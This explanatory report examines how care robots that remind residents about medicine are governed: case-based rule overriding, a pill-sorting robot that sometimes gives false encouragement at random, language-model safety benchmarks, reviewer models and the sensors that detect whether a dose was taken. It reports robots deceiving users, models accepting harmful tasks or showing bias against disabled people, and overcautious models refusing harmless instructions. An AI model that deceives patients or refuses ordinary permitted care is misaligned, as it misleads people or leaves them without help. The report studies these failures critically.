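| Disapprove | Yes | Blocks it |
| Approve | Yes | Allows it only if it fits the robot's character |
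| Disapprove | No | Allows it unless it clashes with the robot's character |

The robot's character consists of three settings: how much it values autonomy, how much it values wellbeing, and how much risk it will accept. The 2023 robot's value settings ran from 1 to 10, and the 2024 formulas fit the same range. When the practitioner's cases support breaking a rule, the action has to pass three tests:

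1. The value that the practitioner wanted to protect must score above a positive threshold. This threshold falls as the robot's setting for that value rises.
2. The other value must not score below (C − 10)/10, where C is the robot's setting for it. The limit is −0.7 at a setting of 3 and −0.1 at a setting of 9.
3. The action's highest risk must not exceed (e^(R/4.17) − 1)/10, where R is the risk setting. The limit is about 0.03 at a setting of 1, 0.23 at 5 and 1 at 10.

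If the action fails any of these tests, the governor blocks it. When the cases oppose an action that breaks no rule, the governor blocks the action only if it is too risky or pushes the value the practitioner wanted to protect below the limit in the second test. The governor therefore lets the robot break a rule only when doing so fits both the practitioner's judgment and the robot's character.

### A first missed dose in numbers

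The autonomy scores are fixed, as given earlier, at 0.5 for logging and −0.7 for reporting. The governor models wellbeing with a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that here starts at −1, and uses the most likely value, which is the curve's peak at −1 + (α − 1)β.

The shape of the curve, α, depends on the medicine's impact, ε, which is 1 for a painkiller, 2 for a blood-pressure tablet and 3 for insulin. These give α values of 10, 4.5 and 1.65, using the formula α = 1.325ε² − 9.475ε + 18.15. The scale, β, shrinks with each consecutive missed dose. For logging, β is e^(−2.65 − n/2) + 0.01, where n is the number of consecutive missed doses, including the current one. For a first missed dose, β is about 0.05285, so the wellbeing score for logging a missed blood-pressure tablet is −1 + 3.5 × 0.05285, or −0.815. The score for reporting it is the absolute value, 0.815.

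| Medicine | Log the first missed dose | Report the first missed dose | Log the third in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | −0.524 | 0.524 | −0.768 |
| Blood-pressure tablet | −0.815 | 0.815 | −0.910 |
| Insulin | −0.966 | 0.966 | −0.983 |

The software searches for the peak only in steps of 0.05. With steps counted from −1, the three scores for logging a first missed dose become −0.50, −0.80 and −0.95.

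These scores restrict what the character settings can do. Suppose the practitioner's cases support logging for the sake of the resident's autonomy, and logging passes the other tests. With a wellbeing setting of 3, the limit is −0.7, so the robot can log a first missed painkiller but not a first missed blood-pressure tablet. At a setting of 1, the limit is −0.9 and it can log the tablet too. Insulin scores below −0.9 even with the coarser steps, so no setting from 1 to 10 lets the robot merely log a missed dose, which is a sensible safeguard even if nobody intended it.

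Rounding can also change whether an action passes. At a wellbeing setting of 2, the limit is −0.8, so logging the tablet fails at −0.815 but passes at −0.80. The scale also compresses the lowest scores. The score for insulin barely changes between the first and third missed dose, while the painkiller's score falls steeply, even though missing three doses of insulin is far more dangerous than missing three doses of the painkiller.

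### Four characters in six cases

In their 2024 simulation, Ramanayake and Nallur gave four robots the same rules and case base but different characters. Two put autonomy first, but one was cautious about risk and the other was bold. The third was moderate on everything but leaned slightly towards autonomy. The fourth was bold and put wellbeing first. The six simulated cases paired each of the three medicines with either zero or two earlier missed doses. In every run, the resident did not take the medicine but kept snoozing and acknowledging the reminders until the robot reset its timer or the simulation ended.

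| Case | Autonomy, cautious | Autonomy, bold | Moderate | Wellbeing, bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Painkiller, none missed before | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then logs | Reminds, then logs | Reminds, then alerts |
| 2. Blood-pressure tablet, none missed before | Reminds, then alerts | Reminds, then alerts | Reminds, then alerts | Alerts |
| 3. Insulin, none missed before | Alerts | Alerts | Alerts | Alerts |
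| 4. Painkiller, two missed before | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then logs | Keeps reminding | Alerts |
| 5. Blood-pressure tablet, two missed before | Alerts | Alerts | Alerts | Alerts |
| 6. Insulin, two missed before | Alerts | Alerts | Alerts | Alerts |

In cases 3, 5 and 6, all four robots alerted the care worker as soon as the resident acknowledged a reminder but didn't take the medicine. The practitioner agreed with the reporting rule in those cases, so the robots had no grounds for overriding it. The robots' characters affected their behavior mainly when the medicine was a painkiller.

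In Case 2, the running example, the practitioner's verdict was to alert the care worker after some further reminders, and three of the robots did that. The resident had instead agreed that her nurse would be told after three missed days. No character setting could make the robot follow that agreement, because it can't log the dose unless the practitioner's cases support logging. Somebody would have to change the rule or add cases that reflect what she wants.

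In Case 4, two reasonable objections together lead the robot to nag. The practitioner favoured logging the missed painkiller, but after two earlier missed doses the wellbeing score for logging had dropped to about −0.77, too low for the moderate robot's character. The robot also ruled out an alert, because the practitioner's cases weighed against it and it would reduce the patient's autonomy, so it kept reminding her. By the autonomy formula, the seventh follow-up reduces her autonomy as much as an alert would, and she still hasn't received any help.

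### What the ethicists thought

Two ethicists rated each robot's behaviour in each case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Of the 48 ratings, 37 were 4 or 5, ten were 3, and one was 2. One ethicist gave the 2 to the moderate robot for its repeated reminders in case 4. The cautious robot behaved the same way in that case, and both ethicists gave it a 3.

The difference may have come from the instructions. Ramanayake and Nallur asked the ethicists to take account of the robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's opinion, so the ratings partly measure whether each robot acted in character. In case 5, all four robots did the same thing, but the second ethicist gave the two robots meant to favor autonomy a 3 and the others a 4 and a 5. The ethicist had expected the first two to put autonomy first, even against the practitioner's opinion. Consistency helps a care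 facility know what it is installing, but it is unlikely to make an alert more acceptable to a resident who objects to it. With only two raters, a one-point gap could easily be a difference in taste.

Ramanayake and Nallur say their simulation is not intended for real use, which would need more precise rules, more accurate scores and better-researched characters. They also point out that each character setting is a single number. A robot strict enough to report a missed painkiller immediately can't merely log a missed blood-pressure tablet, because the formulas treat the tablet as more important. Yet a resident might want that if she needs the painkiller to get out of bed in the morning. They think a different way of representing character could solve this.

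A care facility can also tune the robot by changing its cases, and Ramanayake and Nallur recommend updating them regularly as ethical expectations change. But a short-staffed facility could add cases that favour logging over calling its staff. The character settings would limit this if someone other than the facility controlled them, but in the published design, whoever sets up the robot chooses them. No trial with real residents appears to have followed the 2024 simulation.

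### A robot that chooses between truth and false praise

A robot can also choose its action directly from recorded cases, with no rule to override. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues describe a Nao robot that helps an older person practise sorting pills. The person may get frustrated and give up, so after each attempt the robot either tells the truth about the result or offers false encouragement. The earlier objection to false praise, that people act on what they hear about their medicines, applies here. Chen and colleagues treat whether the lie is acceptable as a question for their surveys.

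The robot classifies each situation by whether the person's performance is acceptable or poor and whether she is calm or frustrated, which gives four possible situations. For each one, the case base holds the probability of telling her the truth and the probability of deceiving her. It has separate sets of cases for ordinary people's opinions, which the researchers call "folk morality", and for utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics. The designers choose in advance which set the robot will use.

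The probabilities come from two surveys in early 2020. One collected 100 valid responses from the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. For the other, the researchers invited 30 ethics experts and received 22 responses. The experts had to answer according to each ethical theory rather than give their own opinions. Unlike the public, they could answer "uncertain".

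*Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Chen, Surendran and colleagues, 2022) compares the pill-sorting answers with answers about letting a child win a board game. When the adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row, respondents were significantly less willing to allow deception about the pills than about the game. This held for the public and for every theory except social justice theory. When each had made only one mistake, the difference was significant only under the ethics of care. The paper reports no correction for running six tests on each comparison, so the weaker results, such as the one for Kantian ethics, could be due to chance.

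They also left out the "uncertain" answers, which made up 22% of the experts' responses on pill sorting and 38% on the game. This is common in survey analysis, but it discards information a robot could use. If an expert isn't sure whether a theory permits lying about someone's pills, that doubt is a reason for the robot to tell the truth.

### Whether chance should decide

Once the robot has found the matching case, it chooses among the options at random, weighting each by its probability, a method known as roulette wheel selection. If 80% of respondents favoured the truth and 20% favoured false encouragement, the robot would give false encouragement about one time in five. In Chen and colleagues' example, a calm person who is doing acceptably well makes a mistake, and the robot randomly selects deception and performs a "happy motion".

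The stated reason for using probabilities is to avoid repetitive behaviour. This makes sense for gestures, since people would soon tire of a robot that always waved the same arm, but it doesn't explain why the robot should choose at random whether to lie.

Drawing lots can be fair when two people have equal claims to the last place in a clinic, but a person sorting pills has no competing claimant. The 20% who would accept a lie disagree with the other 80% about how to treat her, and lying to her one time in five satisfies neither group. It also means that, purely by chance, the robot might mislead her on Tuesday but not on Monday after she makes the same mistake.

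According to Penn State's description of the project, one aim is to reproduce "an average human ethical choice", or a choice that reflects expert consensus. If most people oppose the lie, both the typical choice and the majority's choice are to tell the truth every time, whereas a random draw matches the spread of opinion over many sessions. The robot could follow the majority, or lie only when support is nearly unanimous, and still pick its gestures at random.

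The same problem would arise with the blood-pressure tablet. If 60% of practitioners would log a missed dose and 40% would tell the nurse, a robot that chose at random in those proportions would call the nurse for about two missed doses in five, even in identical circumstances, and the resident couldn't predict which. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot also weighs its cases, but it always picks the opinion with the most weight, so it gives the same opinion in the same circumstances until somebody changes the case base.

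### Later surveys

Chen and colleagues planned to test the pill-sorting robot with people. Their cases also relied on the 2020 surveys, which concerned how one human should treat another, and on the untested assumption that the same judgments apply to robots. *From HHI to HRI* (Borenstein, Melo Cruz and colleagues, 2023) calls this "largely an open question".

The same research group, Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues, took up that question in three online surveys in early 2023, reported in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*. They asked one group about deception by a human (86 people after exclusions), another about deception by a robot described in text (82), and a third about deception by a robot shown in videos (78). Across the versions of the pill-sorting scenario, 76% of answers opposed deception by the human, 86% by the robot described in text, and 77% by the robot in the videos. Melo Cruz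 and colleagues conclude that people judge robots and humans similarly.

If the robot used the figure from the text survey, it would have a 14% chance of lying after each mistake. Over ten mistakes, the person would have about a 78% chance of hearing at least one lie, even though the great majority of answers opposed lying to her.

The written explanations also raise doubts about the facts the robot uses to describe a situation. Respondents who rejected deception outright most often explained that mistakes with pills can cause serious harm or death. Across all three surveys, only one explanation for the pill-sorting answers mentioned whether the person was calm or frustrated, which is one of the two facts the robot uses to find a case. People may be influenced by things they don't mention, and Melo Cruz and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about emotion or performance. Still, a case base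 that recorded which pills were in the wrong compartment would better reflect what respondents said they cared about.

The respondents were American adults, about 40 years old on average, giving their opinions on how a robot should treat a 70-year-old in imagined scenes. None of them interacted with the robot. Shim and Arkin (2016) had studied well-meant robot deception in person with older people, but before the case-based design existed. No published trial seems to have tested the pill-sorting robot's choices with someone who was learning to sort pills.

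Surveying people about every new situation is slow, so designers might ask a language model for the verdicts instead. *What Should a Robot Do?* (Rogers, Webber and colleagues, 2024) compared people's and language models' verdicts on robot deception. They agreed in high-risk scenarios, where both put safety first, but differed notably in low-risk ones. A model might therefore give acceptable verdicts on insulin but misjudge how people feel about a skipped painkiller, the case in which the simulated robots' characters made the most difference.

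## Governing a care robot that uses a language model

A care robot can also use a language model to talk with the resident or to plan its actions. The governors described so far choose from a short list of actions that people can check in advance. A language model can produce any sentence, and a planner that uses one can combine the robot's basic movements in ways that nobody listed.

Suppose the robot asks the resident whether she means to skip her blood-pressure tablet, and she says, "Not today, it makes my head swim. I'll have two tomorrow." The if-then rules from earlier would register only a refusal. A language model could also pick up the possible side effect and the plan to double the dose, and offer to call the pharmacist about both. But it might tell her that two tablets tomorrow will be fine. That reply could harm her as much as a wrong action, and it would not appear on any list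 of actions to score.

*Medication counseling with large language models* (Sabel, Wingren et al., 2026) describes a prototype, built for a pharmacy-robot project, that advises customers about emergency contraceptive pills. An early version followed a fixed graph of conversation steps and was too rigid, because customers describe their illnesses in their own words. For example, someone with Crohn's disease is unlikely to mention a "severe malabsorption disorder", the term in the project's table. Language models handle varied wording better, but they gave confident wrong answers and could skip a required step when the conversation left the expected path.

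Sabel and colleagues also note that language models tend to accept what users tell them without checking. If the resident asks, "I've had that one already, haven't I?", the model may agree. The robot should answer from the dispenser's record and make clear that the record doesn't prove the resident took the medicine.

### How language models judge robot tasks

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) used text-only tests to examine how language models treat disabled people in robot tasks. The first test gave descriptions of people to GPT-3.5 and a small open model, Mistral 7B, and measured the probability of each possible answer. When choosing who should cook dinner, GPT-3.5 favoured non-disabled people over disabled people by an average of 67 percentage points. It chose a pitying face for the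 robot to show blind people, and gave them low trust as partners in factory work. A care robot with the same bias might be less likely to accept a blind resident's word that she has taken her tablet.

In the second test, four chatbots available in December 2023 rated tasks as acceptable or not. Taking away a person's mobility aid was the only harmful task that all four accepted. The chatbots rejected openly harmful labels, such as "sexual predation", more reliably than plain descriptions of harmful acts. Similarly, an instruction to "put Mum's tablets away on the top shelf" could be mistaken for tidying, although it puts her medicine out of reach.

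Azeem and colleagues ran each prompt once per condition, on models that are now old. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 models released up to April 2026. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to give one patient another patient's medicine. Another language model judged the text plans against the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

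On average, the models violated a principle in 54.4% of cases, but the rate ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. Newer models generally did better. A version of GPT-3.5 had a violation rate of 93.3%, whereas the median for proprietary models was 23.7%. The median for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, was 72.8%. This is a problem for a care home that wants to keep residents' health information off outside servers, because the models it can run on its own computers are often less safe.

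Some of the safer models also refused many harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third. A medication robot with this fault might not bring a resident her own tablet when it is due. None of the nine categories of harmful instruction concerns a patient who declines her medicine, so a good score doesn't show that a model would respect her refusal.

### Three arrangements

Designers can govern a language model in at least three ways. The table applies them to the resident who wants to skip today's tablet and take two tomorrow.

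| Arrangement | What it guarantees | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions contain written principles | Nothing, though it may make good behaviour more likely | The model endorses the double dose, or loses count of the missed days |
| A second model reviews each proposed reply or action | That every proposal gets a check, but not that the check is right | The reviewer misses the bad advice or blocks a harmless reply, and has nothing to review if the first model never proposes an alert |
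| A separate rule-based governor alone can dispense or alert | No dose or alert outside the rules, provided the governor itself works | The language model misreports what she said, or gives bad advice about tablets she already has |

### Written principles

A robot constitution is a set of written rules that the model receives with each request. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated constitutions from pictures. They used an image generator to add a danger, such as a small child beside the robot, to photographs of ordinary homes and offices. A language model then wrote rules to prevent harm in the altered scenes. To improve a rule, the model repeatedly described a situation in which following it would go wrong and amended the rule to cover that situation.

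To refine a constitution, the language model supplies both a difficult case and an amendment, and people review the text before a robot uses it. An amendment could turn "report missed doses" into "report missed doses unless the prescription has changed". GenEth also uses difficult cases to refine a principle, but it relies on an ethicist for the verdicts.

Sermanet and colleagues tested the constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark, in which a model judges whether an instruction is undesirable in a situation described in text or shown in a picture, and its answers are compared with people's. On the questions based on injury reports from American hospitals, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 89.7% of the time without a constitution, 94.7% with the best generated one, and 87.6% with Asimov's three laws. These questions had only 163 human labels, so a five-point gap could reflect about eight answers.

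The best result across the whole benchmark, 84.3%, is the average of 87.7% in normal use and 80.9% in a mode that simulates a compromised model. Without a constitution, the model scored 83.6% in normal use, about four points lower. Some of that difference may come from the wording of the question, which was vaguer for the model without a constitution. The constitution that scored best is nearly 300,000 characters long, far too long for a resident or nurse to check.

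A shorter constitution is easier to read but leaves more for the model to interpret. One of the generated examples includes rules to "communicate any potential issues or concerns to the appropriate personnel" and to "respect the privacy and property of others". These rules conflict when the resident skips her tablet, because telling the nurse would communicate a concern but intrude on the resident's privacy. The constitution's first rule puts safety and wellbeing above everything else, which could lead the robot to send an alert over a single missed painkiller.

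Designers could replace such general rules with the steps the resident agreed to, and Sermanet and colleagues recommend adapting constitutions to their setting. The model would still have to follow those steps. When Nakao and Takemoto added a general reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 least safe models, the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. One medical model's refusal rate for harmless instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. Better models might respond well to a specific agreement, but a simple counter would still track three missed days more dependably.

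### A second model as reviewer

A model can sometimes recognise a risk when asked about it and still give an unsafe reply. In *GrandGuard*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 500 text prompts that carry particular risks for older people, including requests that invite unsafe medication advice. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 95.2% of the prompts as unsafe when asked to classify them, but only 45.0% of its replies to them were safe, meaning that they mentioned the age-related risk and avoided encouraging it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave safe replies to 89.8% of the prompts, GPT-5.1 to 56.2% and GPT-4.1 mini to 22.6%. These figures combine medical risks with others, such as financial scams.

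The gap is a reason to make checking a separate step. But when the models were shown their own unsafe replies, they identified the problem in at most 40.2% of cases. General-purpose moderation models did no better, catching between 5.7% and 38.0% of the unsafe prompts.

Fan and colleagues then trained one of these moderation models on examples from their own collection. It caught 92.3% of unsafe replies and, judging by its published scores, wrongly flagged about 6% of safe ones. Half of the replies in the benchmark were unsafe, but a home robot should produce far fewer. If ten replies in every 1,000 were unsafe, the moderation model would catch about nine of them and also block about 58 harmless ones, each time giving the resident a stock phrase instead of an answer. It could perform worse in real use, because many of the test prompts came from a language model and resembled the training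 examples.

Another version of the reviewer follows a written policy that carers can edit, so a care home could add its own rules about medicines. This version caught 85.5% of unsafe replies. Fan and colleagues warn that such safeguards can reduce older people's autonomy. The benchmark treats a prompt as unsafe if it places an older person in a risky situation without precautions. A reviewer using that standard might treat skipping a blood-pressure tablet as dangerous and block the reply "All right, I'll leave it for today."

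### A governor that controls the dispenser

In the third arrangement, the governor controls the dispenser's lock and the only account that can message the nurse. The language model talks with the resident and sends the governor short reports, such as RefusedTodaysDose. The governor applies the three if-then rules for the blood-pressure tablet and counts the missed days itself. The language model can draft a message to the resident's son but can't send it. The governor's own timer triggers the alert even if the model never mentions the missed tablets. Designers can also check a small set of rules for conflicts, which they can't do for every sentence a language model might produce.

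Some recent designs for general-purpose robots also put rules outside the planner. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes RoboGuard, which uses a language model to turn predefined safety rules into logical constraints for the robot's current surroundings. This model never sees the user's prompts. Adapting rules to the surroundings could help with a rule such as "keep her medicine within reach", which depends on where she is sitting. But if the model translates a rule incorrectly, RoboGuard could enforce the wrong constraint. *LabGuard* (2026) describes a similar system that turns written laboratory rules into checks on a robot's controller.

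*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a procedure that checks a plan against the relevant rules and revises it a limited number of times. If the plan still breaks a rule, the procedure revises the goal, and it refuses the task if no safe and feasible goal remains. A care robot should call the nurse at that point instead of refusing, because doing nothing is not a safe default when a patient has missed insulin.

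The governor still depends on the language model's interpretation of what the resident says. "I'm done with those tablets" could mean that she has taken today's or that she is giving them up. If she is giving them up but the model reports the tablet as taken, the governor resets its count and does not alert the nurse.

*Physical AI* describes a planner that could reduce such errors. It scores several candidate actions, including "none of these", and uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to decide which to keep. The method sets a cut-off from earlier examples with known answers, so that the remaining candidates include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The robot acts if one candidate remains and asks a person if there are several. For the resident's remark, "taken" and "refused" might both remain, and the robot would ask her which she meant. The 90% probability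 would hold only if she talks much like the people in the examples, and even then the right answer would be missing about one time in ten.

The governor also can't stop the model from telling a patient that two tablets tomorrow will be fine, and she could act on that advice if she has a box of them in the kitchen. Sabel and colleagues had their system check a table of safe medicines instead of relying on the model's answer, and they gave each step of the conversation a risk level. A reminder robot could similarly answer any question about doses with a pharmacist's fixed wording, then offer a call. The model could chat freely about less risky subjects, with a reviewer checking its replies.

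Checking one reply at a time can miss pressure that builds up slowly. Even if the governor limits the number of reminders, the model might mention strokes whenever the resident asks for tea, and each remark could pass review. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, argue that safeguards should cover the course of a whole interaction, and that prompting and moderation mostly reduce risk without enforcing any guarantee. Their own system intervenes when a conversation drifts in an unwanted direction.

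### From text tests to physical robots

The figures from Azeem, Nakao, Fan and their colleagues all come from text tests, and ASIMOV adds still pictures. Text tests may make a model look safer than it would be when controlling a robot. Nakao and Takemoto cite earlier work in which models that refused harmful requests in ordinary conversation were more likely to accept them when they had to answer in a robot's command format. Their own test used a command format, but it gave each model a correct description of the room, whereas a real robot has to work out what is there.

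Sermanet and colleagues tried their constitution on live video, with a person on a video call in place of a robot. The system correctly rejected using a knife on someone's hand, but it also rejected cutting a banana because it classed the banana as fragile. A medication robot that applied its rules this literally might refuse to press a tablet out of its packet because that would damage the packet.

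There is less evidence from physical robots and live use. RoboGuard has run on real robots, and Ramnauth and colleagues used their system for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming difficult behaviour in schools, but none of these uses involved giving medicine to older people. LabGuard has run only in simulation. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) lists eldercare projects including Grace, a voice assistant that combines rules with a language model. Grace's pilot study covered technical feasibility, acceptance and the relationship with users.

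A physical robot can also mishear. If a resident with a soft voice says "I'm not taking it" and the microphone misses the "not", the language model, the reviewer and the governor all work from the wrong sentence. The governor therefore needs evidence about the tablet that doesn't depend on what the robot heard.

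## Detecting whether the medicine was taken

Rule 1 for the blood-pressure tablet depends on the condition NoIntakeDetectedFor30Minutes. The governor treats this condition as a fact, but most dispensers detect only an open lid or an empty compartment, and their software infers from that whether the resident took the tablet. If the inference is wrong, the governor can apply every rule correctly and still remind a resident to take a tablet she swallowed at breakfast.

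### From the dispenser to the stomach

The dispenser releases a dose, then the resident collects it, puts it in her mouth, and swallows it. She can stop after collecting it or after putting it in her mouth.

| Evidence | Furthest step it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Release log | The dispenser released the dose | The tablet jams or stays in the tray |
| Lid sensor | Somebody opened the container | She takes nothing out, or several doses at once |
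| Weight sensor under the tray | Somebody collected the dose | She leaves the tablet on the table |
| Camera | She put it in her mouth and seemed to swallow | She spits it out later, or her hand hides it |
| Spoken confirmation | She says she swallowed it | She is remembering yesterday's dose, or wants the robot to stop asking |
| Sensor inside the tablet | The tablet reached her stomach | The receiver fails, or she isn't wearing it |

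Researchers often rely on lid sensors. *A computational framework for longitudinal medication adherence prediction in breast cancer survivors* (2025) treats each opening of a smart bottle as a dose taken, because this gives more detail than surveys or pharmacy refill records. This assumption is reasonable for studying habits over months, when some errors cancel out, but a governor has to act on a single reading.

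Zary, Mohamed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 13 studies in *The performance of digital technologies for measuring tuberculosis medication adherence*. In people with tuberculosis, pillboxes' success at recognising good adherence ranged from 25% to 99% when measured against pill counts. The definition of adherence explains some of this variation. In one Tanzanian study, the figure was 79% when the box had to record at least 95% of doses, and 25% when it had to record every dose.

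Few published dispensers check more than whether the medicine was collected. *A Systematic Review on Pill and Medication Dispensers from a Human-Centered Perspective* (Gargioni, Fogli and Baroni, 2024) covers 56 papers from 2013 to early 2023, of which 35 described designs or very early prototypes. Eleven mention infrared sensors, which can detect a hand at the outlet or a pill in a compartment. Six describe dispensers with a camera, but several of those use it to read prescriptions, recognise pills or make video calls. One prototype follows the user's movements with a Kinect, a motion sensor made for video games, and talks them through taking the dose. Its designers intended it particularly for people with dementia, but tested it on 20 university staff and students without dementia.

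The governor should therefore store the last step a sensor detected and its time, instead of just "taken" or "missed". If the resident collected the tablet and no sensor shows what happened next, the dose is uncertain. Rule 3 already counts uncertain days alongside missed ones, but Rule 1's condition would need a more accurate name, such as NoCollectionDetected.

### What cameras can show

A camera can help someone find their medicine without detecting whether they take it. In *Assist-As-Needed*, Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues (2025) programmed Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, to find a pill bottle, lead the person to it and ask them to confirm that they had taken the medicine. In the laboratory test, 12 healthy adults looked for an empty bottle, and opening the cap counted as finishing the task. The robot helped them find the bottle faster, but the test couldn't show whether it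 would notice if someone hadn't taken a tablet.

Counting the tablets in a person's hand gives evidence that a lid sensor can't. In *Objective Assessment of Medication Adherence Through Automated Pill Detection*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a program on 60 staged photographs for a prescription of four pills per dose. It recognised 28 of the 30 correct doses and 27 of the 30 wrong ones. A robot that could do this could warn a resident who was about to take two blood-pressure tablets, but the photograph wouldn't show whether she swallowed either.

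A much larger test involved tuberculosis patients in Shenzhen, who film themselves showing the medicine, putting it in their mouth and swallowing it. *An Artificial Intelligence Supervision Program to Improve Video-Observed Therapy* (Guo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reviews these videos. One part checks whether the medicine is in the picture, and another uses the images and the positions of the patient's joints to check whether they put it in their mouth and swallowed. The program approves a video only if both checks pass.

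Specialists judged 7,237 videos for comparison with the program. The program approved 88.1% of the videos that showed all three actions and flagged 72.7% of those that didn't. Of its 1,822 flags, 671 (about 37%) were for complete videos. The community health workers responsible for checking the videos had approved all 7,237, including the 1,584 incomplete ones. Guo and colleagues blame heavy workloads and add that the workers' pay partly depended on high adherence.

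These results may not apply to a care robot. The patients were about 35 years old on average, and the trained program can recognize only a red tablet and a black-and-orange capsule. The test excluded videos with other people or moving objects in them. The patients also deliberately showed the camera what they were doing, whereas a resident at breakfast may have her back to the robot. The program cannot detect when someone spits the medicine out after seeming to swallow it.

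### Sensors inside the tablet

An ingestible sensor comes closest to proving that somebody took a dose. In two American studies that Zary and colleagues reviewed, the sensors detected at least 95% of doses that staff watched patients swallow. *Ingestible electronic sensors to measure instantaneous medication adherence*, a review of research up to 2021, gives a range of 68% to 90% in real clinical settings, where people didn't always use the equipment as intended.

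In 2017, American regulators approved Abilify MyCite, an antipsychotic tablet with a sensor that signals to a skin patch. Its manufacturer has since withdrawn it from sale, according to *The LAI–Oral Antipsychotic Efficacy–Effectiveness Paradox in Schizophrenia*. MIT News' *Pills that communicate from the stomach could improve medication adherence* describes a newer capsule with an antenna that breaks down in the body. MedBound Times' *Ingestible RFID Capsules Could Confirm Medication Intake From Inside the Body* reports laboratory and animal tests of this capsule.

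Receivers can also fail. *Feasibility, acceptability, and user perspective of a next-generation wrist-worn receiver* describes a 30-day pilot in which one of 15 participants had a faulty wrist reader that couldn't detect swallowed pills. A governor relying on that reader would have treated the wearer as having stopped taking medicine.

Better detection also takes away a resident's freedom to skip a painkiller without anyone knowing. For a low-risk medicine, an uncertain record may be better than an ingestible sensor.

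### How many alerts are false

Suppose residents miss 50 of 1,000 doses, and a hypothetical sensor catches 95% of the missed doses and wrongly flags 3% of the doses taken. It would produce 47.5 true alerts (0.95 × 50) and 28.5 false ones (0.03 × 950), so about 38% of its alerts would be false.

In general, if *m* is the share of doses missed, *s* the share of misses caught and *f* the share of taken doses wrongly flagged, the share of alerts that are false is *f*(1 − *m*) / [*f*(1 − *m*) + *sm*]. With the same sensor, the result depends heavily on how often residents miss doses:

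| Doses missed per 1,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false | Misses not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 29.7 | 76% | 0.5 |
| 50 | 47.5 | 28.5 | 38% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 95 | 27 | 22% | 5 |
| 200 | 190 | 24 | 11% | 10 |

The more reliably residents take their medicine, the more likely it is that a missed-dose alert is false. In a South African hospital study included in Zary and colleagues' review, a digital pillbox agreed with pill counts on about 99% of 489 doses, but patients had taken six of the nine doses it recorded as missed.

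A less accurate detector does much worse. With the Shenzhen program's error rates, a detector would produce about 36 true alerts and 113 false ones per 1,000 doses for residents who missed 5% of their doses. This comparison is rough because an incomplete video doesn't always mean a missed dose.

Waiting for three missed days, as the resident's agreement specifies, removes many false alerts. If errors on different days were unrelated, the sensor in the illustration would wrongly flag three particular days in a row only about 27 times in a million. But errors often repeat. If the resident empties a week's tablets into an egg cup on Sunday, a lid sensor will register no openings on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and the nurse will get a false alert.

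The three-day rule can also delay true alerts. When someone misses doses three days in a row, the sensor would detect all three misses about 86% of the time. Otherwise, it records at least one missed dose as taken, and the count starts again from zero.

Asking the resident can correct a false alert, but her answer can also hide a missed dose. In an Indian tuberculosis programme, patients phoned in to report each dose, and health workers called those who hadn't. Using urine tests as the reference, Zary and colleagues report that adding the answers from those calls raised the share of adherent patients correctly identified from 70% to 85%, but lowered the share of non-adherent patients correctly identified from 61% to 39%.

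### What each error costs

A false alert can send a nurse across town to a resident who took her tablet hours ago. Zary and colleagues warn that health workers may begin to ignore unreliable data, in which case true alerts lose their value too. The resident may also stop trusting a robot that keeps reporting doses as missed when she has taken them.

A phone call costs less than a visit and may be useful even when the alert was wrong, because a resident whose tablets make her dizzy might mention it. After the Shenzhen program began prompting calls, 67.7% of patients reported side effects, compared with 35.6% under the earlier system. Guo and colleagues think the extra contact probably explains the increase, although they compared patients from different periods.

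If the sensor records a missed dose as taken, nobody checks on the resident. The error could go on for months if she opens the lid every morning but leaves the tablet inside.

A mistaken second reminder can lead to a double dose, which for a blood-pressure tablet could make the resident dizzy enough to fall. The robot should therefore avoid telling her she hasn't taken it, and could instead say, "The compartment is empty. Did you take the tablet?" A dispenser can also withhold another dose based on its record of the last release, although this doesn't help if she keeps a spare box of tablets in the kitchen.

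Gargioni and colleagues found that none of the 56 papers explained how to correct the medication plan after a missed dose. Only some medicines are safe to take late, so the pharmacist should enter a cut-off time for each medicine. After that time, the robot should stop offering the dose.

### Faults in loading, supply and connection

A dispenser can record every dose as collected on time even if the resident took the wrong medicine, for example because somebody put the evening tablets in the morning compartments. In nine of the reviewed papers, patients or carers fill the device by hand, which Gargioni and colleagues call slow and error-prone. In three others, the device uses doses packed in advance, which reduces sorting errors at home, though somebody could still load another person's packs.

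If the robot finds a mismatch, it should lock only the affected compartments, because locking everything could keep the resident from medicines she needs. It should tell her why they are locked and call the pharmacist at once. If she may already have taken a wrong tablet, the robot should call for urgent medical advice.

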